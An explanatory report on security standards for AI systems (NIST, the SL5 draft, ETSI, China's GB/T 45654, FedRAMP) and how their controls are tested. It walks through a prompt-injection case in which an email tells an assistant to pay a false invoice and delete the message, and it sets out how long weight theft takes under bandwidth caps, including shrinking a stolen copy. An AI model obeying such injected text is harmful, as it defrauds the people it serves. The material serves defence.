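Most identity controls would not stop a prompt injection. An agent that obeys a malicious email still has its own valid identity and credentials, so it will pass every identity check. The controls help afterwards, when investigators need to know which agent made a payment and for whom. They also let organizations give an agent narrower rights than its user has.

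The information in the last row of the table could let a payment system refuse a request that originated in a stranger's email, even though the agent is genuine. Booth and colleagues don't explain how to track the origin of text once a model has summarised or rewritten it, and this may be the hardest technical problem in the project. A cautious system could treat everything the model writes after reading the email as coming from the stranger.

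Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and whether a user may see an answer that the agent has assembled from several sources. They also ask, separately, how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit its impact once it has happened.

By August NIST had more definite advice, drawn partly from the comments on the paper. In its post, NIST criticises people who share their own passwords with agents. It also warns against long-lived API keys, codes that give access to an online service. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, and companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

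NIST's preferred replacement is a token, a digital pass that expires quickly and covers only certain actions. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, provides tokens, and an extension can tie a token to a secret held by its owner so that a thief can't use a copy. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows permissions as specific as a single transaction. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens.

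A reader commented under the August post that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. This is true of broad permissions, since an agent with access to "payments" can pay anyone. The objection is weaker for narrow permissions, because a token that allows only a £240 payment to one named supplier leaves the agent almost nothing to decide.

NIST and the joint guidance differ most on human approval. The six agencies want a person to approve every high-impact action. NIST accepts that approval has a place but warns of consent fatigue, where people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login requests until they accept one. The two positions are compatible if a company first removes most of the agent's dangerous permissions, so that few actions need approval.

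| Question | Joint guidance | NIST concept paper | NIST August post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Filters as partial mitigation, plus limits on tools and privileges | Asks how to prevent it and limit its impact | Does not discuss it by name |
| The agent's identity | Its own keys or certificates, and an entry in a trusted registry | Asks what information an identity needs and whether it should be temporary | Its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that runs it |
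| Access | Minimum for the task, with a check on each request | Asks how to set a minimum for unpredictable tasks | Short-lived tokens with a narrow scope |
| Human approval | Before every high-impact action | Asks how to link an approval to a particular person | Sparingly, to avoid consent fatigue |

The NIST project is still at an early stage, so for now a company that wants an agent has to write the agent's permissions itself. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk, reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper and refers to a planned demonstration project. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments, and NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, accepts more on a rolling basis. NIST staff followed the August post with another in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity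 Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

### An email assistant with calendar and payment tools

Suppose the office manager of a building firm has an AI assistant that reads her email, keeps her calendar and pays suppliers. She gave it her own passwords, so it can do anything she can. The firm has £60,000 in the bank.

A criminal emails a false invoice for £4,800 to a manager who uses an AI assistant to pay bills. The email also contains instructions for the assistant to pay a new account and delete the message. If the filter misses these instructions and the assistant follows them, the bank's records will show the manager logging in and paying a bill.

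The firm can state the threat in four lines:

- **Assets:** the money, and the private contents of the mailbox and calendar.
- **Attacker:** anyone who can send an email, but who cannot log in as the manager or change the assistant's software.
- **Mechanism:** the model treats text in an email as instructions and carries them out with the manager's tools.
- **Objective:** no outside email can send money to a new account, or private information out of the firm, unless a person approves the exact details.

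The firm first gives the assistant its own account. While the assistant uses the manager's passwords, the bank and the mail server can't tell the two apart, so they can't apply different limits to them. The next step is limiting the assistant's access, and the six agencies give two examples of what to avoid: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

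The firm then applies the Willison and Bista rule. Each session, meaning the text the model is currently working from, gets stricter limits as soon as it contains anything from outside the firm:

| Action | Once the session contains outside text | While it contains only the manager's instructions | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Only the message already open | Any message in her mailbox, after which the stricter limits apply | A misleading summary |
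| Send email | Write a draft for her to send | Send to colleagues | She sends a bad draft without reading it |
| Read the calendar | No | Her calendar only | The model misreads an entry |
| Change the calendar | Propose a meeting for her to accept | Add and move her own meetings | Nuisance proposals |
| Pay a supplier | Submit a supplier's name, order number and amount for checking | Pay suppliers on file, up to £500 a day in total | Early payment of a genuine order, or a mistaken payment of up to £500 a day |
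| Add a supplier or change bank details | No | No | A criminal deceives the manager herself |
| Delete logs or change its own permissions | No | No | Someone does it through an administrator's account |

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. The firm should probably also write "never pay strangers" in the assistant's instructions, but this can't guarantee that the assistant will refuse, because the model processes the instructions and the criminal's email as tokens in the same calculation.

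The payment row restores some of the separation that a parameterised query provides. The assistant fills in three fixed fields, and nothing in them can act as a command. The attacker can still choose what goes into them, so ordinary software must find a matching order before it pays the account already on file. If the firm added a "notes" field for a second AI model to read, the attacker could put instructions there and the protection would be gone.

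With these limits, the false invoice fails even if the model follows its instructions. The assistant can submit the £4,800 payment, but the software refuses it because no order matches. A criminal who knew the details of a genuine order could make the firm pay its real supplier early, which is annoying but easy to put right. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so the record of failed tool calls can also give the firm an early warning.

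Some honest invoices won't match an order, and a firm can send these to a manager for approval. Suppose 40 invoices arrive each day and 36 match. The manager can check the other four carefully, but if she had to approve all 40, she would soon do so without reading them. The approval screen should take the supplier and the amount from the payment software. If it showed the assistant's description instead, an assistant compromised by prompt injection could describe a £4,800 payment as a £48 refund.

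An attack can also reach the assistant through its memory. If the assistant saves notes on an outside email and reads them a week later, the criminal's text may come back in a session that appears to contain only the manager's instructions. The firm can label such notes as outside text, so that the stricter limits apply whenever the assistant opens them.

The manager can no longer tell the assistant to read an email and follow whatever instructions it contains, which may be the main reason she wanted an assistant. The joint guidance would probably restrict the assistant further, since paying suppliers is hard to describe as a low-risk task. The firm could follow the guidance by removing the £500 allowance, and would lose very little because ordinary software already pays 36 of the 40 invoices.

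## Writing a control that staff can carry out

A programmer could set up the building firm's £500 daily limit on payments without asking what it means. ETSI's standard gives much less guidance in its requirement that developers whose model weights could be confidential "put proportionate protections in place". One company might use a password and another armed guards, and both could call their protections proportionate.

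Operational detail is the information staff need to carry out a requirement. It covers who acts, on what, when and up to what limit, what evidence they keep, and what must be true for the control to work. For the building firm's limit, the evidence is the bank's records, and the control works only if the assistant cannot change the bank details on file.

### Two versions of one control

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of information out of a system. The SP 800-53 control SC-7(10) tells organisations to prevent it and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency they choose. NIST's January 2026 outline and the SL5 draft both adapt this control to AI:

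| | NIST outline | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The organisation | The organisation |
| On what | Information that would help an attacker mount privacy attacks on the data or the model | The weights of the company's most important models |
| When | Deployment and maintenance | Whenever data leaves the protected area |
| Limit | None | A hardware cap on the outbound data rate, with no figure |
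| Evidence | Exfiltration tests, with a frequency that may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is | Exfiltration tests, with the frequency left blank, plus bandwidth accounting and monitoring |
| Assumptions | A leak may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it | The weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave |

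NIST says that "additional protections are needed" but does not name any. Its advice on testing is more specific: testers can check whether an attacker can input data that makes the model reveal more of its training data, because extraction works better when the attacker already knows part of that data.

Thiergart and colleagues specify that the weights, and every system that needs direct access to them, go in an isolated part of the network called a Weight Enclave. A physical device limits how fast data can leave the enclave. This limit is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if staff do not notice the attempt.

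The two documents use the same control number for different leaks. NIST addresses a model that reveals secrets in its answers. A bandwidth cap would barely affect that, since a patient's diagnosis fits in a few hundred bytes. The SL5 draft addresses someone copying a file of several terabytes, which NIST's tests with planted data would not detect. A company that reports "SC-7(10) implemented" could therefore have either protection without the other.

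NIST's assumption about training makes sense for a company that screens job applicants, but it would be a mistake for a developer of frontier models, whose checkpoints are valuable before deployment.

Neither version specifies who is responsible, but the SL5 draft does so elsewhere. Its rule on dual authorisation (approval of a sensitive action by two people) requires at least one custodian with the company's highest clearance to take part in any operation on the weights.

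### How long a theft would take

Thiergart and colleagues list the bandwidth threshold among their open questions, and tell companies to calibrate it to the size of the model and the threat. The basic calculation is short. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the connection carries *r* bits per second, then, because a byte is eight bits:

time in seconds = 8 × *S* ÷ *r*

The figures that follow are illustrative. For a model of 2 terabytes and a cap of 10 megabits per second, the time is

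8 × 2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds

or about 18.5 days. A state that has spent years getting into the network can wait that long. With a cap of 100 kilobits per second, which is slightly more than the gigabyte a day in RAND's example, the same theft takes about five years. The model would probably be obsolete by then.

Thieves do not have to take the file as it is. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a thief could round each one to 4 bits before sending it. The copy would be somewhat worse than the original but a quarter of the size. Smaller models are easier still to steal:

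| What the thief sends | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second | 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 185 days | 5.1 years |
| Rounded copy, 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days | 46 days | 1.3 years |
| Small model, 20 gigabytes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |

The last row shows why the draft's assumption about size matters. A cap that protects a 2-terabyte model for five years protects a 20-gigabyte one for less than three weeks. Thiergart and colleagues say that a company needs other controls if the weights are not substantially larger than the outputs, but do not say how much larger the weights must be.

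The time needed to steal a model can also depend on the number of enclaves, and the draft allows a company to have several, in different buildings. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own cap of 100 kilobits per second, a thief with access to all of them can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 185 days.

The thief has to share the connection with legitimate traffic, which helps the company. A thief who used all of it would hold up everyone else's work, and staff would soon investigate. A thief who used only a tenth of a 10-megabit connection would need 185 days to copy the full model, which gives the company's monitoring more time to find the theft.

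All these figures assume that weights can leave only through the capped connection. Under the draft, however, larger transfers go by encrypted physical media, so a company also has to control who can copy weights to a disk and take it out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues require "appropriate physical safeguards" for this, but staff would have the same problem with that phrase as with ETSI's "proportionate protections".

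### What the cap costs

A low cap also slows legitimate output. If an English word takes about six bytes, a connection of 100 kilobits per second carries roughly 2,000 words a second, enough for a few hundred researchers reading answers on their screens. But a one-megabyte image would take 80 seconds to leave the enclave and would delay everything queued behind it.

Companies close to automating AI research may produce far more text than people can read. Suppose a company runs 10,000 automated researchers in an enclave, each writing 20 words a second, for a total of 9.6 megabits per second. A cap on outgoing data high enough for all this text would let a thief take the full model in about 19 days.

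Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. A company can combine results before they leave, or move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. It can also remove the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. If nine tenths of the text is reasoning, removing it would reduce what the 10,000 researchers need to less than 1 megabit per second, and the theft would take more than six months. The strongest models could also send out only high-level plans for experiments, and less capable models outside the enclave would carry them out.

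These measures make the company's work harder to check. Researchers often read a model's reasoning to find out why it did something odd, and they would have to do this inside the enclave or store the reasoning there for later.

The cap is hardest on companies that train one model across several sites. Each enclave must stay within a single facility, and enclaves cannot connect to one another over a network. The draft says that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules. Its one speculative alternative is to synchronise the sites once a day by physically carrying disks between them. Accelerators normally synchronise after every step, so this would require a very different training method.

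### Encryptors, signed code and data screening

The SL5 draft is more exact about links between buildings. Each link needs at least two encryption devices, one after the other, from different suppliers. Both must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The suppliers must differ because a flaw in one company's firmware or key management is unlikely to be in the other's product. If a state has a one in ten chance of knowing a usable flaw in each device, and the flaws are independent, its chance of getting through both is one in a hundred.

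An engineer could buy equipment to this specification, and an auditor could check it by reading two labels. But the labels would not show whether the devices' flaws are independent. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different companies producing the devices, so two brands built around the same chip would comply, and one flaw in that chip might defeat both. The specification would be better if it also required the company buying the devices to compare their main components.

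A link with two devices in series also fails more often than a link with one. If each device is out of service 0.1 per cent of the time and the link stops when either fails, expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. The draft leaves open how to provide backups for devices that block all traffic when they fail, and whether anybody can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryptors.

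The draft is equally specific about software. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature can run inside a Weight Enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. AI models may generate and run experiments without full human review, but only in confined environments elsewhere on the network. Researchers can therefore tell where each kind of work is allowed. The draft doesn't say how often staff should review the list of approved programs, so the company has to set that schedule itself.

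A signature shows that someone approved a program, but the program can still be harmful. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which an intruder runs approved operations in an order that leaks data, even though each is safe by itself. They propose that the accelerator's firmware check the order, or that companies combine operations into larger units and verify each unit. They also say that current accelerators lack mechanisms to prevent these attacks. A company could be unable to buy a chip that satisfies this part of the control, even if its staff understand what it requires.

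Data from outside is the hardest case, because the draft requires screening for adversarial content, such as poisoned data and jailbreaks, that it admits detectors may miss. The procedure around the unreliable detector is nevertheless quite specific:

1. All outside data goes into a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems.
2. Automated detectors examine it, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data.
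3. Data that passes can move to internal systems.
4. Data that fails, or that the detectors cannot process, goes into quarantine for people to review.
5. The company records which version of the detector screened which data.

The last step is a sensible response to a weak detector. When a better version comes out, staff can find everything that only the old version checked and scan it again. Without that record, a company would have to rescan all its data or hope that nothing had got through.

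Step 4 needs another sentence, because the draft does not specify what happens to flagged documents that nobody reviews. It requires human review before anyone clears or rejects quarantined data, but it also lets a company review only a sample. Sampling will appeal to large companies. If a company takes in 10 million documents a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers get 10,000 harmless documents a day. If each person reviews 100 a day, that is work for 100 people. Since nobody may clear or reject a flagged document outside the sample, the safest reading is that it stays in quarantine.

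Many of the draft's other controls give much less detail. For ten of the controls on suppliers and purchasing, the guidance starts with an instruction to apply another NIST publication, SP 800-161, and adds only a sentence or two. This is reasonable in a first draft, but a purchasing manager would need both documents to carry out these controls.

### "Shall" and "should" in the ETSI standard

In ETSI's standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company has to satisfy every "shall" that applies to it in order to conform, and can conform without following any "should". The choice of verb therefore decides how much of the detail is binding:

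| Subject | What organisations "shall" do | What they "should" do |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Document how they got it, where it came from and how the model uses it | Record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time |
| Logs | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches |
| Recovery | Adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI | Ensure that they can restore a known good state |
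| Testing | Test everything they release as part of a security assessment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning |

In several rows, the requirement is of little use unless the company also follows the recommendation. A company can conform by keeping logs that nobody reads. It can also conform by recording that its training data came "from public websites, collected during 2025". If researchers later announce that somebody poisoned a particular page for two days in March, the company will not know whether its copy is affected. ETSI explains that developers need the address and date to check this, so it is odd that ETSI only recommends recording them.

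ETSI is clearer than the other publishers about who should act. Twelve of the 13 principles in its standard begin with a line naming the groups mainly responsible, such as developers, system operators (the organisations that deploy a system) or data custodians (those that control the data). The principle on communication with users names them in its individual provisions instead. A hospital that buys a chatbot can use the standard to separate what it has to do itself from what it should demand from the supplier.

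Few of ETSI's provisions set a specific limit. Developers who give customers access to a model through an API, which lets other software connect to it, must apply controls against attacks through the API. ETSI gives a cap on the rate of access as an example but doesn't specify a number. System operators choose controls based partly on cost and their company's tolerance for risk, so two operators with the same model could reasonably choose different protections.

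Leaving the number out makes sense because the standard covers very different uses. *A world first*, ETSI's (2026) own account of the standard, lists uses that include a hospital's appointment chatbot and a software company's fraud detector. A cap of 100 queries an hour for each customer might suit the chatbot, but it would not work for the bank in the earlier example, whose detector has to check about 42,000 payments an hour. ETSI has put the worked cases in a separate guide, TR 104 128.

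One of ETSI's most practical provisions sets no numerical target. It requires developers that supply parts of a model to others to publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each part so that recipients can check for changes. ETSI does not name a hashing method, so the provision will stay valid when better methods appear, but a careless developer could use an old one that attackers know how to defeat.

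### Numbers in China's GB/T 45654

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025), contains far more figures. It took effect in November 2025 and covers services that offer AI-generated content to the public. It also supports the process providers use to register these services with the authorities.

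Most of the figures concern what the data and the model's answers contain. The standard lists 31 types of risk, from incitement to subvert state power and ethnic discrimination to breaches of privacy and unreliable medical information. Assessors check for them as follows:

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Threshold | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random, with no set size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Main text |
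| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable | Main text |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | Appendix |
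| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | Appendix |

For each item, the appendix, which the standard labels "for reference", gives a method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance. An assessor with no knowledge of the company could start work from it the same day. Together, the figures also require some providers to filter data after collecting it. If all of a provider's sources contained 5 per cent bad material, only 95 per cent of its data would be acceptable and it would fail the manual check.

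The last two rows are a good way to stop a provider from gaming a target. A model that refused everything would pass the test on forbidden questions but fail the test on permitted ones. The permitted questions include ones about China's history, culture and political system, which a cautious provider might otherwise block.

In the standard's English translation, "should" sometimes marks an optional check and sometimes a required one. Providers "should" store certain safety data separately, and the appendix makes that check optional. They "should" also have records that users agreed to have their input used for training, but the appendix treats a missing record as a failure.

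The appendix is less precise about the attacks that concern most security frameworks. Providers have to monitor inputs for injection attacks and regularly inspect the model for backdoors. For both, assessors check that the provider has a technical method and records of using it, but the appendix doesn't specify a detection rate or a set of test attacks. A provider with a poor backdoor detector could therefore pass if it kept good records, whereas a provider whose model gave 101 bad answers to 1,000 questions would fail.

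This imbalance probably reflects what people can measure. Anyone can count forbidden words or unsuitable answers, but a company that finds no backdoors may have a clean model or may have failed to detect them. CSET's translators note that the Chinese word in the title can mean either "safety" or "security", and that the document mostly uses it to mean preventing accidents. A foreign company that adopted the figures as a security standard would be applying them to something they do not cover.

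### When a number is worth having

Open wording gives a control flexibility, but staff can't act on wording that its publisher has to clarify. NIST (2026) defends such wording in slides for a May working session, saying that the controls in SP 800-53 "offer flexibility" for the particular security needs of AI. But in April, NIST (2026) had put up for discussion what it meant by "standard cybersecurity practices apply", a phrase in its draft Cyber AI Profile.

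Numbers also have problems, most obviously that they go out of date. A cap that suits today's models becomes too generous when developers learn to fit the same abilities into a file a tenth of the size. The Chinese standard requires updates at least weekly to its list of 10,000 or more keywords and at least monthly to its test questions. But it sets no minimum for how much must change, so a provider could comply by replacing one question a month.

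Test questions also lose their value when developers train on them. The standard encourages providers to improve a model with a bank of risky questions and then test it again, but does not require a different bank for the final assessment. The bank needs only 2,000 questions, so a model could learn to handle those and still answer badly when a user words a request differently. Withholding some questions from the people who train the model would be an easy remedy.

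A numerical requirement borrowed from another field can be expensive to meet. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for machines that process the most important models, using an NSA specification for shielded enclosures. The specification requires 100 decibels of attenuation across a wide range of frequencies, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets through. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether AI racks need the full specification or a reduced one. Until that is settled, a company that orders thousands of shielded racks may pay for protection it does not need, but if it waits, it may have to replace its racks later.

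A number is much easier to revise when the reasoning behind it is included. The SL5 draft requires new background checks every 18 months for staff at the lowest clearance level and every 13 months at the highest. It refers readers to a separate document for vetting details and does not itself explain these intervals. A personnel manager can follow the rule immediately but cannot tell from the draft whether 15 months would be acceptable. For bandwidth, the draft explains its reasoning clearly but gives no specific setting for an engineer to enter into the device.

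A formula would solve the bandwidth problem without fixing one figure for every company. Let *S* be the smallest copy worth stealing, in bytes, *n* the number of enclaves that hold the model, and *T* the time in seconds for which the company wants to delay a thief. The cap for each enclave is then:

*r* = 8 × *S* ÷ (*n* × *T*)

Suppose the smallest useful copy is 500 gigabytes, the company has four enclaves, and it expects the model to lose most of its value within two years. The cap comes to about 16 kilobits per second for each enclave, or roughly 330 words a second. With this figure, the company could write its own version of SC-7(10):

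- **Who and what:** the head of network security installs a hardware device on every connection out of each enclave, including those that administrators use.
- **When:** before anyone loads the weights.
- **Limit:** 16 kilobits per second in total for each enclave.
- **Evidence:** every month, a team that does not report to the head of network security tries to send a large dummy file out by each route and records the rate.
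- **Assumptions:** no useful copy is smaller than 500 gigabytes, and nobody can take a disk out without a second person's approval.
- **Recalculation:** whenever the company opens another enclave, trains a smaller model or learns of a better way to compress one.

If the company cannot work with 330 words a second, it could keep more of its research inside the enclaves, close some of them or accept a shorter delay. A delay of six months would allow four times the bandwidth. The company's managers should make that choice, because an engineer under pressure to speed up the connection may not know how long the model needs protection.

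## Testing whether the controls work

A company can test its bandwidth cap by sending a dummy file out of its enclave every month. This can show that the cap works as designed, but not whether it would stop a thief, who might carry a disk out instead.

A control can be present without operating, and it can operate without stopping an attack. Suppose the building firm from the earlier example buys a filter that checks incoming emails for malicious instructions before its AI assistant reads them. The filter is present if somebody has installed it. It operates if every email passes through it and it flags the kinds of message it was built to flag. It stops the attack only if a criminal who keeps trying to get the firm's money still fails. Most assessment schemes concentrate on presence and operation, which are much easier to check.

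### Examine, interview and test

SP 800-53A, which NIST last revised in January 2022, contains assessment procedures for the controls in SP 800-53. They use three methods. Assessors examine things such as policies, settings and logs, interview staff, and test the control. NIST's *Test*, a glossary entry, describes testing as exercising something under specified conditions to compare "actual with expected behavior". For the firm's filter, the methods might work like this:

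| Method | What the assessor does | What this can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the filter's settings and last month's logs | The filter is on and has flagged some emails | Emails that reached the assistant by another route |
| Interview | Asks the office manager what she does with a flagged email | She knows the procedure | Whether she follows it on a busy day |
| Test | Sends ten emails with known malicious instructions | The filter flags what its maker says it flags | The same instructions in new words |

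Assessors normally take the expected behaviour from the control's own text. AC-6(10), for example, bars ordinary users from executing privileged functions, so an assessor can log in with an ordinary account, try a privileged command and see whether the system refuses. A refusal is good evidence that the control operates, but an intruder might steal an administrator's password and never need an ordinary account.

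Testing whether the controls work requires someone who will try anything that might get past them. SP 800-53 lists penetration testing as a separate control, CA-8, and includes it only in the high baseline. An agency could therefore assess every control in the moderate baseline without asking anyone to try to break in.

Assessors also choose how closely to look and how much to look at. At the basic level of coverage, NIST asks for a representative sample of the things under assessment. If 500 servers have the same settings, 20 of them are a fair guide to the rest. Sampling works badly for malicious emails, though, because criminals can write new ones after the assessment, so there is no fixed population to sample from.

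Some tests don't need an assessor. NIST (2016) counts an automated check as a test if software compares a system's desired state with its actual one. A program could confirm every hour that the filter is on, which is better than a person confirming it once a year, but neither check would show whether the filter is effective.

### Tests in the European standards

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is worded more ambitiously. It requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but sets no threshold for passing. The requirement could mean resisting every attack, which no language model could do because some attack will always succeed, or it could mean resisting only one.

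ETSI requires companies to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, can't rely on the supplier's results alone, because the model may behave differently with the hospital's own documents and settings. ETSI only recommends retesting after a major update, although an update can easily invalidate the earlier results.

ETSI refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for how to evaluate systems against the standard. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described the document as still in development, so buyers should check its status before putting it in a contract. A company can conform to the standard without using TS 104 216, because ETSI lists it as informative.

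ETSI has done something similar for internet-connected household devices. Its TS 103 701 explains how to assess products against a baseline standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's cybersecurity agency as saying that the method makes test results comparable. For AI results to be comparable, the guide would have to specify more than what each test covers. If one laboratory tries 50 jailbreaks against a chatbot and another tries 5,000, their results will not be comparable even if both follow the same provision.

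The draft European standard for high-risk AI, prEN 18282, has a whole clause on verification and testing. What follows rests on the headings of that clause, which show its subjects but not how strict its requirements are. CEN-CENELEC list these:

- Life cycle triggers, presumably the events that call for a test.
- Types of cybersecurity testing.
- Poisoning resistance, adversarial and confidentiality testing.
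- Testing for exploitation of the model or algorithm.
- Composite and red-team testing, in which testers can combine attacks as a real intruder would.
- Acceptance criteria.

Adversarial testing has subheadings for choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and stating what the attacker knows. The last is useful because a defence that stops known attacks may fail against someone who has studied it. Poisoning has no such subheading, though it would be just as useful there. For example, the bank's test of its fraud detector depends on whether the attacker has 200 accounts, 20,000 accounts or a stolen staff password.

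The draft's acceptance criteria take up less than a page, since they and the next clause both begin on page 39. That is too little space for a separate pass mark for every attack and type of system, so the text probably explains how providers should set their own. Providers could then set marks that are too easy. Huawei's pass marks for MindSpore were 80 per cent of the accuracy it had already measured, and almost any product can pass a test set that way. A provider should have to choose the mark before testing and justify it by the harm a failure would cause.

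The triggers matter most for models that keep changing. If an auditor tests the bank's fraud detector in January, the bank will have retrained it about 150 times by June. ETSI (2026) says that audits at a single point in time "are no longer sufficient" for such systems, and its specification TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, ongoing assessment. Every night, the bank could repeat its experiment with simulated payments and reject the new model if it misses too much fraud. That would catch a defence that retraining had broken. The bank would still need people to look for attacks that the nightly test doesn't include.

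### Certificates for companies and products

An auditor certifying a company's management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001 normally reads the documents first, then visits to see whether staff follow them. The auditor is not required to attack the model. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

The Cloud Security Alliance's assurance scheme, STAR for AI, uses the alliance's AI Controls Matrix. At the entry level, a supplier publishes its own answers to a questionnaire about the controls. Customers can use the answers to compare suppliers and notice which questions they avoid, but they are relying on each supplier's description of itself. A higher level adds certification by an outside body.

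Certifiers are also starting to assess particular products and uses. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that the British standards body BSI introduced schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management. Performance tests get closer to what a buyer will use, but they do not test security, because a model can answer ordinary questions very well and still follow instructions in a malicious email.

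Certificates can help a business in court as well as in sales. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement suitable controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Because this protection comes from having the controls, a business has less reason to pay for a test that might show they don't work.

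### FedRAMP 20x

The biggest change in assessment is in FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US agencies. Under its older route, Rev5, a provider writes a security plan, often more than 800 pages long, describing how it implements each control, and an outside assessor audits it. The newer route, 20x, replaces most of those descriptions with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements about the state of the service. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argued that software could continuously perform most of the assessment of a simple cloud service once providers no longer had to write a narrative for every control.

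FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes an indicator that providers make changes by redeploying "version controlled resources rather than direct modification wherever reasonable". In practice, staff edit a stored, dated file and rebuild the server from it instead of altering the running server by hand. Software can then compare the server with the file every few minutes. A provider that checked a model's weights the same way would quickly find out if an intruder had swapped them, whereas a yearly audit might take months to reveal the swap.

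Other indicators are harder to check automatically. FedRAMP also expects providers to persistently review the effectiveness of their security training. Software can count how many employees finished the course, but it can't measure how many would still pay a false invoice. The indicator also arguably requires only the review, so a provider could satisfy it even if every monthly review found that the training had no effect.

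The programme moved from pilot to formal rules this year. It granted the first pilot authorisations for the second phase on 6 March, and six more providers had received theirs by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026). The new rules have applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Under FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), they become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and Rev5 closes to new applicants after 11 June 2027. In *Time for a Change* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects existing Rev5 status to expire by the end of 2028.

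The indicators are only part of what FedRAMP requires. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records a cut from 60 indicators to 46 in May, but ten of the 14 removed became ordinary rules, and mergers account for the other four. More than 150 other rules also apply. The same document gives assessors the more useful job of verifying processes and outcomes as well as reading documents.

FedRAMP 20x removes a lot of writing, and after the pilot FedRAMP praised it for freeing security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". But even a check that runs every five minutes only covers what someone programmed it to look for, so 20x gives much better evidence that controls are present and operating than that they would stop an attack. An agency that buys an AI service through FedRAMP will still need to ask who has tested the model by attacking it and what methods they used.

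### Problems that remain under full compliance

In September 2013, auditors certified the US retailer Target as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard. In November, Target suffered a massive data breach. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) cites the case and examines what could go wrong at an organisation that followed a standard perfectly.

Researchers read three US standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for federal tax information, the payment card standard (PCI DSS), and one of the standards for the electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6). At least three researchers audited each document, assuming that an organisation did only what the text required. They kept a problem only if all agreed on it. Four experts who worked with the standards then judged a sample of the problems against their own experience.

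| Standard | Controls | Problems found | High or extremely high risk | Checked by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Of the 148 problems, 100 came from missing or ambiguous instructions. The payment card standard, for instance, sets no deadline for fixing what a penetration test finds. The tax rules require a review after any "significant change" without defining one, and NIST's outline for AI has the same problem with vulnerability scans. The tax rules also let technicians restore a backup without checking it, which could bring back an attacker's changes. An AI developer that resumes training from an unchecked checkpoint runs the same risk.

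Some of the problems came from incentives. Under the payment card standard, assessors do certain extra checks only if a company has automated monitoring for wireless devices, so a company without it faces fewer checks. The grid expert complained that the regulator fines companies even for problems they report themselves. AI frameworks could easily repeat these mistakes. A developer that hires a very good attack team will have a worse report than one that reruns last year's test, and a framework that penalises the worse report will encourage weaker tests.

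The study's main limit is that the researchers looked for weaknesses in the standards' text and did not count break-ins. None of the three standards covers AI, and all the versions date from 2014 or 2016. The experts checked nearly all the most serious problems but few of the minor ones, so the rate at which they confirmed problems, 36 out of 49, can't be assumed to hold for the rest. The grid expert also noted that other documents in the same series fill some of the gaps.

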